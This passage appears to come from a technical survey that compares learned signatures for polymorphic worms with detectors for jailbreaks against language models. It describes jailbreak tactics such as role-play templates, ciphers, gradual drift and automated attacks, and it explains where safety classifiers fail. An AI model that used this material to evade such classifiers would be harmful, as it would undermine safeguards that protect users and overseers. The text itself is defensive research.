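With one companion per copy, half of the pool is noise, but Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in most runs. A worm's author can easily send two companions per copy, though, and in both series that defeated all three signature types in more than half of the runs.

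A defender can keep the companions out by admitting only flows that take over a server. Tools that detect this by watching the running program existed at the time, but they slowed the server considerably. Perdisci and colleagues also doubted that they would work for worms that attack the operating system rather than an application. Even a perfect tool would let decoys through, because they are inside real copies of the worm.

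### An exploit that works by leaving something out

A learner can also go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead it. Polygraph and Hamsa both assume that an exploit must contain something unusual. In *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (2007), Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues looked for flaws that don't fit this assumption and found one in libpng, a widely used library for reading PNG images.

A PNG file is a series of labelled blocks called chunks. An image with a limited set of colours must list them in a chunk called the palette, and any transparency chunk must come after it. Old versions of libpng skipped a length check on the transparency chunk if the palette was missing, so the chunk could overflow the memory set aside for it. An exploit therefore needs the palette to be absent, but a signature that lists required strings cannot express this condition.

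Van Gundy and colleagues built working exploits for the flaw, replaced the worm code in them with random bytes, and trained both systems on 5 to 200 samples. For comparison, they collected over 147,000 harmless PNG images. The median conjunction, ordered or Hamsa signature missed every exploit, and the best of them missed 82.7%. The best Bayes signature missed 63.11%. They also tried 300 combinations of Hamsa settings, but none improved the results.

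Many of the signatures relied on the time of day. A web server stamps each reply with the date and time, and the attack samples all came from a short period, while the harmless traffic was older. The stamps therefore appeared only in the attacks, which made them excellent features by the systems' criteria. Signatures that relied on them were useful for at most ten minutes for one type of exploit and one minute for the other. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, which treated the string "2026" as a sign of harmlessness, had the same kind of flaw nineteen years later.

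The exploits did have some fixed bytes. One group had to contain the first two bytes of a memory address, the same two bytes that worked so well for detecting the Apache worm. These bytes are rare in ordinary web requests, but 63% of the harmless training flows contained them, because image files consist largely of compressed data, which resembles random bytes. A signature that works in one setting may therefore be useless in another where harmless traffic often contains the same bytes.

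A rule such as "no palette label" would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker could put the label inside another chunk, where a simple text search would find it but libpng would ignore it. To determine whether the palette is missing, a detector has to read the file the way libpng does.

### A minimum number of mistakes

Fixing these weaknesses one by one would not prevent every mistake. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that an attacker can force mistakes on any system that learns from features the attacker can imitate, however sophisticated its algorithm.

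They suppose the true signature is a conjunction of $n$ critical byte strings. For each critical string, the attacker supplies lookalikes, which seem just as likely to be the critical string under the statistics the learner uses. A critical string and its lookalikes form a *reflecting set* of size $r$. The learner has to find the right string in each of the $n$ sets, so there are $r^n$ possible signatures.

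The learner receives one sample at a time and labels it malicious or harmless. It then receives the correct label and can update its signature before the next sample. The table shows how many wrong labels the attacker can force in the worst case, with logarithms to base 2.

| Restriction on the learner | Mistakes the attacker can force | $n$ = 2, $r$ = 16 | $n$ = 5, $r$ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $n \log r$ | 8 | 20 |
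| No false positives allowed | $n(r-1)$ | 30 | 75 |
| No false negatives allowed | $r^n - 1$ | 255 | 1,048,575 |

In the example with $n$ = 2 and $r$ = 16, two critical strings are each hidden among 16 candidates, so there are $16^2$ = 256 possible signatures.

If the learner may make either kind of mistake, the attacker sends a sample with 8 of the first 16 candidates and all 16 of the second set. The sample is malicious if the true first string is among the 8, which the learner cannot determine. In the worst case it guesses wrong, and 8 candidates remain. Further samples reduce them to 4, 2 and 1, so the learner makes four mistakes on the first string. It makes another four on the second, for a total of 8. The logarithm is to base 2 because each sample halves the candidates. An algorithm that guesses at random is right about half the time, and Venkataraman and colleagues accordingly prove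 a bound half as large for randomised learners, which is 4 in this example.

A learner that may never flag a harmless sample can at first flag only samples that contain all 32 candidates. The attacker sends working attacks that leave out one lookalike at a time, and the learner misses each of them because the missing string could have been a critical one. Each of the two sets has 15 lookalikes, so the learner makes 30 mistakes. This generalises the decoy-dropping attack on Polygraph.

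If the learner must never miss an attack, it has to flag every sample that could be one. The attacker sends harmless samples that each contain one candidate from each set. There are 256 such pairs and only one is the true signature, so the learner raises 255 false alarms. Each false alarm rules out only one pair. A working attack is much more informative because it rules out every candidate it doesn't contain.

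If the learner has an allowance of $t$ for the forbidden kind of mistake, the bounds fall to $(n-t)(r-1)$ missed attacks and $r^{n/(t+1)}-1$ false alarms. In the example, an allowance of one lowers both to 15.

The attacker can't force many more than the basic 8 mistakes on a well-designed learner. A learner could list every signature that is still possible and follow the majority. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner can discard at least half of the list, so 256 candidates allow at most 8 mistakes. The list soon becomes too long to handle, but Venkataraman and colleagues point to an older algorithm, Winnow, which doesn't need the list and makes on the order of $n(\log r + \log n)$ mistakes.

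This suggests that much of the harm from decoys comes from refusing to risk false alarms. Suppose an exploit needs two critical strings and the attacker adds 400 decoys, 200 for each. A learner that never risks a false alarm can miss 400 attacks, which in the infection model above means about 330,000 infected machines. The majority method makes at most 15 mistakes, counting both missed attacks and false alarms, which would mean at most about 15,000 infected machines. Network operators have good reason to avoid false alarms because attacks are rare, but an attacker can exploit this caution.

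The bounds also assume that the learner has to classify every conceivable sample correctly, including odd ones that no honest user would send. In practice it has to recognise only attacks and the traffic that normally occurs. Venkataraman and colleagues define an overlap ratio $d$, the largest share of the critical strings that appear together in normal traffic. If a signature has ten critical strings and normal traffic never contains more than five of them together, $d$ is 0.5. For learners that add up weighted scores, as the Bayes signature does, the bound then falls to

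$$\log_{1/d} r.$$

With ten critical strings and $r = 16$, the general bound is 40 mistakes. It falls to about 26 if the overlap is 0.9 and to 4 if it is 0.5. When the overlap is small, attacks and normal traffic differ widely, so the learner doesn't need to identify exactly which strings are critical. A rule that fires when most of the suspicious strings are present will separate the two, even if some of those strings are lookalikes.

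Some of the theorem's assumptions favour the defender: every label is correct, the learner can update after each mistake, and the true signature never changes. Under these conditions the learner eventually gets the signature right, which it might never do otherwise. For the theorem to apply, the attacker must know which features the system uses, though not its exact settings, and convincing lookalikes must exist. Venkataraman and colleagues argue that they did for the systems of the time, and that they probably would for any system based on traffic statistics. The proof doesn't cover features that an attacker can't imitate.

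### The structure of the worm's code

A detector can examine what a worm's code does instead of matching its bytes. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Worm Detection Using Structural Information of Executables* (2005), start from the observation that most worms contain machine code that the victim's processor can run directly. Even if the worm's author encrypts the rest, the decryption routine has to be executable.

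Their system divides this code into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. It then draws an arrow from each block to every block that can run next. The result is a control-flow graph, a map of the routes execution can take. Two programs can have the same graph even if few of their bytes match, because an author can use different registers (the processor's small storage slots), replace an instruction with an equivalent one, or move blocks within the file without changing the graph.

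An author could also attach useless code to each copy, which would change the graph as a whole. The system therefore compares small connected pieces of the graph, each with the same fixed number of blocks, and treats two code samples as related if they share such pieces. To avoid chance matches, it colours each block by the kinds of instructions it contains, so a block that calls the operating system can't match one that only does arithmetic.

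Network traffic isn't labelled to show which parts are code, and on common Intel processors almost any sequence of bytes can be read as instructions. The structure also helps separate code from data, because real code forms large clusters of connected blocks, while random data produces isolated blocks and small fragments that the system can ignore.

This approach can detect a worm that has no constant bytes. But a worm doesn't need a particular graph to succeed, because the graph describes the code that runs after the break-in, and the flaw in the server puts little constraint on that code. Kruegel and colleagues acknowledge that a worm's writer could alter the graph as well, though doing this automatically for every copy is harder than changing bytes.

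### Conditions derived from the attacked program

The most direct way to find a necessary condition is to watch the program under attack while an exploit succeeds. Crandall, Su and colleagues built DACODA to do this (*On Deriving Unknown Vulnerabilities from Zero-Day Polymorphic and Metamorphic Worm Exploits*, 2005). It simulates a complete computer, connects it to the internet and waits for an attack.

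DACODA gives every byte that arrives from the network its own number and follows it through the simulated machine, including any calculations that use it. Programs often compare an input with a fixed value to choose their next step, for example when a web server checks whether a request begins with "GET". Each time a program compares a numbered byte in this way, DACODA records the comparison as a condition. A companion tool, Minos, raises an alarm when data from the network is about to determine which instruction runs next, which is the moment the attacker takes control. The conditions recorded up to that moment describe how the attack reached that point.

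Decoys affect this list only if the program checks them. If the server never checks a header line, the list will contain no condition about that line, even if many copies of the worm include it. The labels are also reliable, because an input counts as an attack only if it takes control of the machine. The researchers observed no false alarms in six months of operation.

They analysed 14 exploits for four operating systems, seven of which their own decoy machines had caught. They concluded that a single long byte string is not an effective signature, and that a set of short strings works only if the flaw lies in a part of the protocol that honest users seldom need. For example, only one string distinguished the Scalper worm from ordinary web traffic, a header line indicating that the message would arrive in pieces. Blocking messages with that line would have stopped the worm, but it would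 also have blocked honest requests wherever sending data in pieces was common.

Crandall and colleagues also disputed how constant the overwritten address is. The address that CodeRed used didn't work on all versions of Windows 2000, but the worm still spread widely. A worm author who accepts a narrower range of victims typically has hundreds or even thousands of addresses to choose from. Van Gundy and colleagues found 35 such addresses in a tiny test program that only opened an image. So an address that looks necessary may be needed only if the worm has to work everywhere.

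Watching one attack reveals the conditions on one route to the flaw, but there may be others. In the terms introduced earlier, the set $L$ of all working exploits is

$$L = \bigcup_i \{x : x \text{ passes every check on route } i \text{ and triggers the flaw}\}.$$

Even a signature that perfectly describes one route will miss exploits that take another, so it is sound but not complete. Vulnerability-based signatures, which Brumley and colleagues proposed in 2006, target the flaw itself and so are meant to cover all of $L$. Van Gundy and colleagues explain that vulnerability-based systems use their access to the vulnerable program, whereas network-based systems have only a stream of bytes.

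For the libpng flaw, Polygraph and Hamsa produced lists of strings that included time stamps and parts of standard web headers. From the program, one can derive a short condition: the image uses a palette and has a transparency chunk longer than 256 bytes, with no palette chunk before it. This condition includes the missing palette chunk because the program's behaviour depends on it, and omits the time stamp, which libpng never reads.

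ShieldGen, a 2007 system, looks for such conditions by experiment. It starts with one captured exploit and a description of the protocol, then creates variants that each relax one of the exploit's features and tries them on a monitored copy of the vulnerable program. If the attack still works, the feature wasn't necessary. Van Gundy and colleagues thought ShieldGen's special rule for overlong fields would probably let it handle the libpng flaw, but they were less confident about omissions in general. ShieldGen doesn't try every combination of features, so if it removed the transparency chunk before it tried adding a palette, it might wrongly treat all images with transparency as attacks.

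These methods need a running copy of the vulnerable software, and they protect only the software they have analysed. DACODA also ran only hundreds of thousands of instructions per second on hardware that could normally run billions, which was barely fast enough for a worm to infect it. A byte signature can run at the edge of a network and protect thousands of different machines behind it. A slow system can derive the condition once for a fast filter to apply, provided the filter can express it.

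### When the attack is itself written in a language

Several of these methods miss worms written in scripting languages. A script is text that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. Kruegel and colleagues state that their system can't detect such worms, because there is no machine code to analyse. Minos would also have missed Santy, a worm that attacked web forums in 2004, because the processor was running only legitimate code.

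Scripts also leave fewer constant bytes. An attacker can write the number 12 in a script as 12, as 3 × 4 or as the length of a twelve-letter word, and the interpreter treats all three the same. The script can also assemble a command's name from fragments while it runs. It still has to get past the flawed web application's checks, so it must meet some conditions. Crandall and colleagues note that DACODA could still analyse an attack of this kind if a suitable alarm replaced Minos.

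A request to a language model can be worded in even more ways, and the model has no comparable list of checks. DACODA works because ordinary programs compare an input with fixed values and run different instructions depending on the result. A language model performs essentially the same arithmetic on every text of a given length, only with different numbers, and no instruction compares the request with a forbidden phrase and then refuses. Tracing each word through the calculation wouldn't separate the necessary words from the decoys, because nearly all of them influence the answer to some degree.

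Language models also have no equivalent of Minos's alarm, which detects mechanically when an attacker has taken control. A model that writes a scam message is producing text as it normally does, so someone has to judge from the meaning whether the text is harmful. A defender can still experiment as ShieldGen does, by removing parts of a request and checking whether the model still complies. But each experiment gives evidence about only one wording and one model, and there is no program path from which to compute the condition for untested wordings.

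## Finding reused jailbreak templates in text

Many jailbreaks share text because people copy templates posted online, though a jailbreak doesn't have to contain any particular text. A detector can search for the shared text, much as Polygraph searched for byte strings that worm samples had in common.

### How templates circulated in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks that ordinary users had shared. Their paper, *Do Anything Now*, is named after a well-known group of jailbreaks in which the model plays a character without restrictions. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

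The researchers used graph-based community detection to find related jailbreaks. This method treats each prompt as a point, links similar prompts, and identifies groups with many links inside them and few links to other prompts. It found 131 groups, which the paper calls communities. Phrases that recur within a group reveal the tactic its prompts share.

Five of these jailbreaks worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 95% of attempts, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for over 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (the units of text a model reads), which gives a detector plenty of text to compare. But even light rewording weakened a safeguard that OpenAI had apparently added by November 2023.

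### A dataset with dates

To find out how long a detector stays useful, researchers need jailbreaks with dates. *JailbreaksOverTime* provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from late February to late December 2023. It describes a malicious prompt as

$$x = e \parallel p,$$

where $e$ is the template, $p$ is the goal and the bars mean that one follows the other. (The paper calls them the exploit and the payload.) The dataset contains only universal jailbreaks, which here means templates that a user can combine with any harmful goal. It excludes jailbreaks written for one goal and those that take several messages.

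About three quarters of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on whether they worked. The researchers recovered 76 usable templates and their votes from 188 archived copies of the site. The votes don't show how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated its use.

Their simulation has two kinds of user. Novices pick a template at random, in proportion to its net votes $v_i$ (votes for minus votes against). Experienced users follow trends, so they pick in proportion to how fast the net votes are rising. The weight of template $i$ is therefore

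$$\phi_i = \max(v_i, 0) \quad \text{or} \quad \phi_i = \max\!\left(\frac{dv_i}{dt},\, 0\right),$$

and the chance of picking it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The simulation draws ten jailbreaks a day, each with an even chance of coming from either kind of user. Three invented templates show the effect.

| Template | Net votes | Votes gained that day | Chance that a novice picks it | Chance that an experienced user picks it | Expected share of the day's sample |
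|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 27% | 60% | 43% |
| C | 10 | 3 | 7% | 30% | 18% |

Template B is already the most common in the sample, although A has more than twice as many votes. As B's votes level off, experienced users move on to a newer template, and mainly novices keep using B. In the simulated data, one template after another comes to dominate the daily sample in this way.

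This is a plausible account of how templates spread and fade, but it relies on assumptions about users that nobody has checked against real traffic. The simulation also ignores a template's votes before the day it went viral, so it leaves out the period when only a few people knew about it. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If few new templates arrived after that, the later changes in the simulated data mostly reflect votes on old ones.

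The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection. Of 2,674 distinct entries, the researchers discarded 1,036 as role-play stories that served a single purpose, and later removed several hundred more that were single-purpose, harmless or otherwise unsuitable. Most of the templates they kept had no harmful request attached, so they gave each one its own from a list of more than 3,900, which means a detector can't succeed by memorising the requests.

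The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. "Benign" means only that a prompt isn't a jailbreak. The researchers examined 1,200 WildChat prompts that had produced toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks among them. The others stayed in the benign set, even if they asked openly for something harmful.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The researchers used the first month of data to train a detector based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. Without further training, its false negative rate gradually rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

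The researchers tried updating the detector by self-training, because having people label every week's prompts is too expensive. Each week, the current detector labels the new prompts, and the researchers treat these labels as correct and add the prompts to the training data for the next version. This works if templates change slowly. A detector trained on last week's template will probably recognise a slightly edited copy, and can then be retrained on that copy too.

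| Detector | Period tested | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | All later months | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | All later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | All later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained once, on the first month | Last month only | 2.5% | 5.5% |
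| Retrained weekly with its own labels | Last month only | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Self-training did as well as human labelling. Meta's ready-made detector, PromptGuard, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. The gap between 2.0% and 0.2% at that rate could partly be chance, because the detector without retraining varied by about two percentage points between runs. The benefit of retraining is clearer at the stricter rate of 0.1%.

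These rates are very low, but the test was fairly easy. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat came from only 76 templates, so each template appeared about 39 times on average, with different goals. In most cases the detector had to recognise a text it had already seen in training.

Self-training also needs enough labelled data at the start. With only one week of human-labelled data, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed without any retraining. It missed 3.3% when the researchers retrained it monthly. To save computing time, they also tried retraining only on the half of the new prompts that the detector was least sure about, but it missed 2.2%, still slightly worse than without retraining. Each round of self-training repeats the detector's mistakes as well as its correct decisions, so if it passes a completely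 new template as harmless, the next version learns that the template is harmless.

### Testing a template with other goals

The same researchers developed a second method, active monitoring, to find templates unlike any in the training data. Like ShieldGen, it changes one part of an attack and checks whether the rest still works. It keeps the template and replaces the goal.

The system starts only after the chatbot has answered. If OpenAI's moderation classifier flags the answer as harmful, another language model splits the prompt into a template and a goal, which it does correctly about 95% of the time. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and gives the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B, a small model. Each request involves a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The researchers chose requests that the test models refused when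 asked directly but answered when combined with well-known jailbreaks. If Mistral-7B's answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the template as a jailbreak.

The system counts kinds of harm because a count of harmful answers could be misleading. For example, a template containing a long story may lead the model to ignore each of ten inserted requests and continue the story with a violent scene. All ten answers are harmful, but they all contain the same kind of harm, so the template scores only one out of ten. A universal template would have produced ten different kinds.

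At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, but many of the additional misses were failed jailbreaks. Some of the false positives were openly harmful requests that Mistral answered without any jailbreak, and they counted as false positives only because the dataset defined them as benign. Others came from the moderation classifier, which sometimes reacted to words such as "wound".

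Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained detector on unfamiliar attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search automatically for text that will defeat a model's safeguards. Among the prompts that led to harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of AutoDAN's and 79% of GCG's, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. Most of active monitoring's misses happened because the splitting step couldn't separate the goal from text that was partly nonsense.

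Active monitoring is too slow to block a prompt before the model answers, and it produces many false alarms. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is a jailbreak, a 1% false positive rate means about 100 false alarms for each real jailbreak. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to show human analysts possible new templates, which they can then add to the faster detector's training data.

### Using a known template to extract the goal

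Active monitoring discards the goal and tests the template, whereas Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, remove the template so that the model can judge the goal. They divide templates into two types. An embedding template surrounds the request with other text, such as a role-play story, and an encoding template rewrites the request in another language or code. With either type, the prompt must still contain the request in some form, or the model couldn't answer it.

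RePD keeps a library of known jailbreak templates and handles each new prompt in four steps.

1. It searches the library for the template most similar to the prompt.
2. It combines that template with a random question from a second list, which produces an example whose template and goal it already knows.
3. It shows the model this example together with the correct split, and asks it to split the new prompt in the same way.
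4. The model states the user's actual request, then answers it or refuses.

For example, if the new prompt hides the scam request in a novel, RePD might retrieve another jailbreak that uses a novel and show the model how to separate its plot from its question. The model can then follow this example to look for the request about card numbers. A second version, RePD-M, uses one model to extract the request and another to respond to it.

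Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeeded. The table compares RePD with the best of the three older defences they tested, which uses another model to paraphrase each prompt first.

| Protected model | Attacks that succeed with paraphrasing | With RePD | With RePD-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 41% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 24% | 13% | 1% |
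| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8% | 4% | 1% |

Using separate models helped a great deal, probably because the model that answers no longer has to deal with the template, but it roughly doubled the time needed. These models are all old and weak by current standards, and RePD worked better on larger ones, so a modern model might well extract the request more reliably.

The false positive rate was 5% or less for both versions in these three cases. But the harmless prompts in this test were 200 one-sentence questions, written by GPT-4, with an obvious and innocent purpose. They don't test RePD's main attraction, which is that it should avoid false positives on honest requests with elaborate framings. For example, a novelist's request for a villain's speech is still harmless once the story around it is removed.

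The library helps RePD stop attacks. In a separate comparison, 34% of attacks on the small Vicuna model succeeded when RePD asked the model to find the request without showing it an example, and 12% succeeded with an example from the library. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 14% and 5%. Attacks using templates missing from the library succeeded somewhat more often, but still less than 15% of the time. RePD depends on its library less than a detector that only compares text, because the instruction to find the request is useful by itself, but somebody still has to keep adding new templates to get the full benefit.

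### Recognising the form of an attack or its content

A detector can also be good at noticing attack framings without judging whether the goal is harmful. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers took about 125 harmful requests on cybersecurity topics and combined each with 912 sets of framing tactics, such as role-play or a claimed moral purpose. They ran three safety classifiers on 114,912 plain prompts and the same number of composed ones. The totals for Llama Guard 3 are the sums of its results for each type of attack.

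| Classifier | Plain prompts flagged | Composed prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 2,102 (1.8%) | 68,992 (60.0%) |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 36,929 (32.1%) | 70,826 (61.6%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97,321 (84.7%) | 60,514 (52.7%) |

The larger Prompt Guard model flagged almost none of the plain requests for help with a cyberattack, but flagged most of them when an attack framing was added. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the framing makes the harmful meaning easier for safety models to interpret. This seems unlikely, because Llama Guard 3, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, flagged far fewer prompts after the framing was added.

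A simpler explanation is that Prompt Guard learns what attacks look like, because developers train it on examples of jailbreaks. An openly harmful request isn't a jailbreak, so Prompt Guard can pass it and still be working as intended. Its output is therefore weak evidence of whether a request's goal is harmful. If this explanation is right, Prompt Guard should also flag many harmless requests in the same framings, which would be easy to test. A company that used only this model would need another filter for people who ask for malware directly.

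The large totals make the percentages for plain prompts look more precise than they are. The plain set repeats each of the roughly 125 requests about 912 times to match the composed prompts, so a different verdict on one request would change the number of flagged entries by about 900. The 2,102 flagged entries may come largely from two requests.

### Looking for unstable answers

*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the idea that attacks are fragile, instead of comparing prompts with known templates. An attacker has often adjusted a prompt carefully until it works, so a small change may break it, while an ordinary question still works with a few misspellings.

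JailGuard makes several altered copies of each prompt, usually eight. It may insert or delete characters, replace words with synonyms, or translate the prompt into another language and back. It sends all the copies to the model and measures how similar the answers are in meaning. For each answer $i$, it lists the similarity to every answer (including itself) and scales the list so that the values add up to 1. The result, $Q_i$, has the form of a probability distribution. JailGuard then compares each pair of lists with a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

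$$D_{i,j} = \sum_{k} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

The divergence is zero if two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. JailGuard treats the original prompt as an attack if the divergence between any pair reaches a threshold, which was 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5.

Suppose there are only three copies. For a harmless question, every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.95, and the largest divergence is about 0.0009, far below the threshold. For a jailbreak, the model might answer two copies the same way and refuse the third. If the refusal has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other answers, the largest divergence is about 1.14. If the model refuses every copy, the answers are alike and the divergence is close to zero, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags any prompt whose copies are all refused.

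JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs correctly, at least 11.81 percentage points more than the other methods tested. The inputs included jailbreaks and prompt injections, which make a model carry out an attacker's instructions. On harmless inputs its accuracy was a little over 80%, so it may have flagged nearly a fifth of them, which would be far too many for a busy chatbot. Open-ended requests could explain some of these false alarms. In the example with three copies, harmless answers would reach the threshold if their similarity fell to about 0.79, and three versions of a poem could easily differ that much. JailGuard also has to query the model several times for each prompt, although four copies worked nearly as well as eight.

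Many attacks are fragile because of how people and programs construct them, but a jailbreak can work without being fragile. Popular templates may be less fragile than most, since they have to keep working while thousands of users paste in different goals and make small copying errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on unseen attacks and recommend adjusting its settings for each model.

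### Whether an attack needs its template

A template can reveal an attack without being necessary to it, like the remnants that the disguise tool CLET left in worms. If a template stops working, an attacker can pursue the same goal by finding another way past the safeguards. The false negative rate of 0.3% in *JailbreaksOverTime* therefore applies mainly to people who keep using templates from a shared pool.

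It is unclear how many attackers reuse templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* suggests that most jailbreaks in real use are universal, and it makes sense that an unskilled attacker would copy a template that already works. But when its researchers cleaned the collection from Shen and colleagues, the single-purpose role-plays they removed outnumbered the universal templates they kept. The collection contains posts rather than records of use, so it can't show how often attackers reuse templates, but it shows that people also write jailbreaks for one purpose.

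Active monitoring comes closer to testing for something every universal template must do, which is work with different goals. Rewording a template therefore doesn't help an attacker unless the new version also works with different goals. The practical test can still miss a template, for example one that defeats the chatbot but not the small model that runs the test. A person who wants one specific answer doesn't need a universal template and can write a framing that works only for that request.

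A service with a narrow purpose can also check whether a message belongs there. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, studied a chatbot that plays patients for medical students. Their system scores each message on professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how distracting it is, then uses the four scores to detect attempts to lead the model off task. On 281 messages from held-out conversations, the best version overall caught 50 of 61 such attempts and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 220 messages. These features don't depend on any template, but they partly define what the researchers counted as a jailbreak. They would be of little use for a general chatbot, where an honest user may ask about anything.

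Developers of general chatbots can train classifiers on generated variants to prepare for templates nobody has posted yet, or look for signs of framing in the model's activations.

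## Classifiers trained on generated variants of known attacks

A defender can use a language model to generate training data for an input classifier, a separate model that scores an input as harmful or harmless. The language model can write many variants of a known jailbreak or, if the defender has no example, requests that break written rules about what users may not ask for. The defender doesn't specify which features the classifier should use, so it has to learn something that the generated texts share and harmless texts lack.

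Polygraph found a worm's invariant bytes in a similar way, by dropping whatever differed between copies from the signature. With generated variants, the defender rather than the attacker decides what varies. If the generator keeps the goal of a request but changes its language, tone and format, the classifier can't rely on those features. But if the generator writes every variant in the same tidy English, the classifier may learn to recognise that style, much as Abbasi and colleagues' detector learned to look for "2026".

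Ready-made filters catch fewer harmful requests when the requests are disguised. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a test of four such filters against ten kinds of jailbreak. The best two caught 81.64% and 76.64% of undisguised harmful prompts, and these rates fell by 24.16% and 37.45% when the prompts were disguised.

### One example of each attack

Attackers had broken many published defences within hours. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers accept this, watch for new jailbreaks, and block each new family as soon as one example turns up. To test the idea, they built a benchmark of six attack families, including requests written in cipher and conversations that drift gradually towards a forbidden subject. Each family has a seen variant, which supplies the examples, and an unseen variant that works a little differently, for instance by using another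 cipher. The training set and the two test sets all use different harmful requests.

For each example, a language model summarised how the attack worked, then wrote similar attacks with other goals, making up to 1,000 attempts per family. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the results.

| Defence | How it uses the generated attacks | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains an existing filter, Llama Guard 2, further on them | Best on both seen and unseen variants |
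| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match them | Strong on seen variants, much weaker on unseen ones |
| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple classifier on the lists | Much weaker on unseen variants |
| Filter with examples | Shows the filter the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt | Smaller loss on unseen variants |
| Protective suffix | Adds a text to every prompt that neutralises known attacks | Sometimes better on unseen variants |

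After one example per family, the fine-tuned classifier cut the success rate of seen variants by 99.6% and of unseen variants by 93.6%, on average over three chat models. The text patterns worked well on seen variants, cutting their success rate more than fifteenfold, but they were less effective on unseen variants because they match wording, which those variants changed.

The generated attacks account for much of the classifier's success. When the researchers trained it only on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds of variant. When they trained it on 1,000 generated attempts per family, about 1.3% did. Training on repeated copies of one text gives a classifier no basis for separating the essential parts from the accidental ones. The extra examples helped the text patterns and the embedding classifier less, only halving the rate at which attacks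 succeeded against them.

Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose. Peng and colleagues think this is partly because those prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples. The unseen variants were a fairly easy test, since the researchers picked them in advance and nobody was trying to defeat this particular classifier.

The approach needs somebody to notice successful jailbreaks afterwards, so it lets the first few through. That is tolerable if an attacker has to use the system for weeks to do damage, but not if a single answer is dangerous. Later, *JailbreaksOverTime* retrained a detector every week on incoming prompts, while Anthropic, where two of Peng's team worked, trained classifiers before any attacks had occurred.

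### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a document that lists kinds of harmful and harmless content in plain language. For the scam example, the harmful list might include "writing a message that poses as a bank", and the harmless list "explaining how to recognise such a message". The real lists concern weapons of mass destruction, and the harmless one includes topics such as high-school chemistry. The team turns the lists into training data in several steps.

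1. A model that has learned to help but not to refuse writes requests covering all the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. The team transforms the texts in ways that keep their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them, adds known jailbreak techniques, and combines several of these changes.
4. A model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks.
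5. Human contractors supply ordinary requests and answers as further harmless examples.

The harmless list keeps the classifier from treating a whole subject as forbidden. If every training example about chemistry were harmful, the word "solvent" would be a good predictor of harm in the training data. Classifiers trained without a harmless list were also worse at stopping attacks, because a classifier that mistakes homework questions for requests about weapons needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

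One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer while the model is still writing it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Let $z_t$ be the classifier's raw score after token $t$, and let $\sigma$ convert a score into a probability. In training, the prediction is

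$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of the training. At the start, every token's score counts separately. By the end, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the system works in use, because it can't take back a decision to stop. Training on the maximum from the outset can be unstable, since only one token at a time then teaches the classifier anything.

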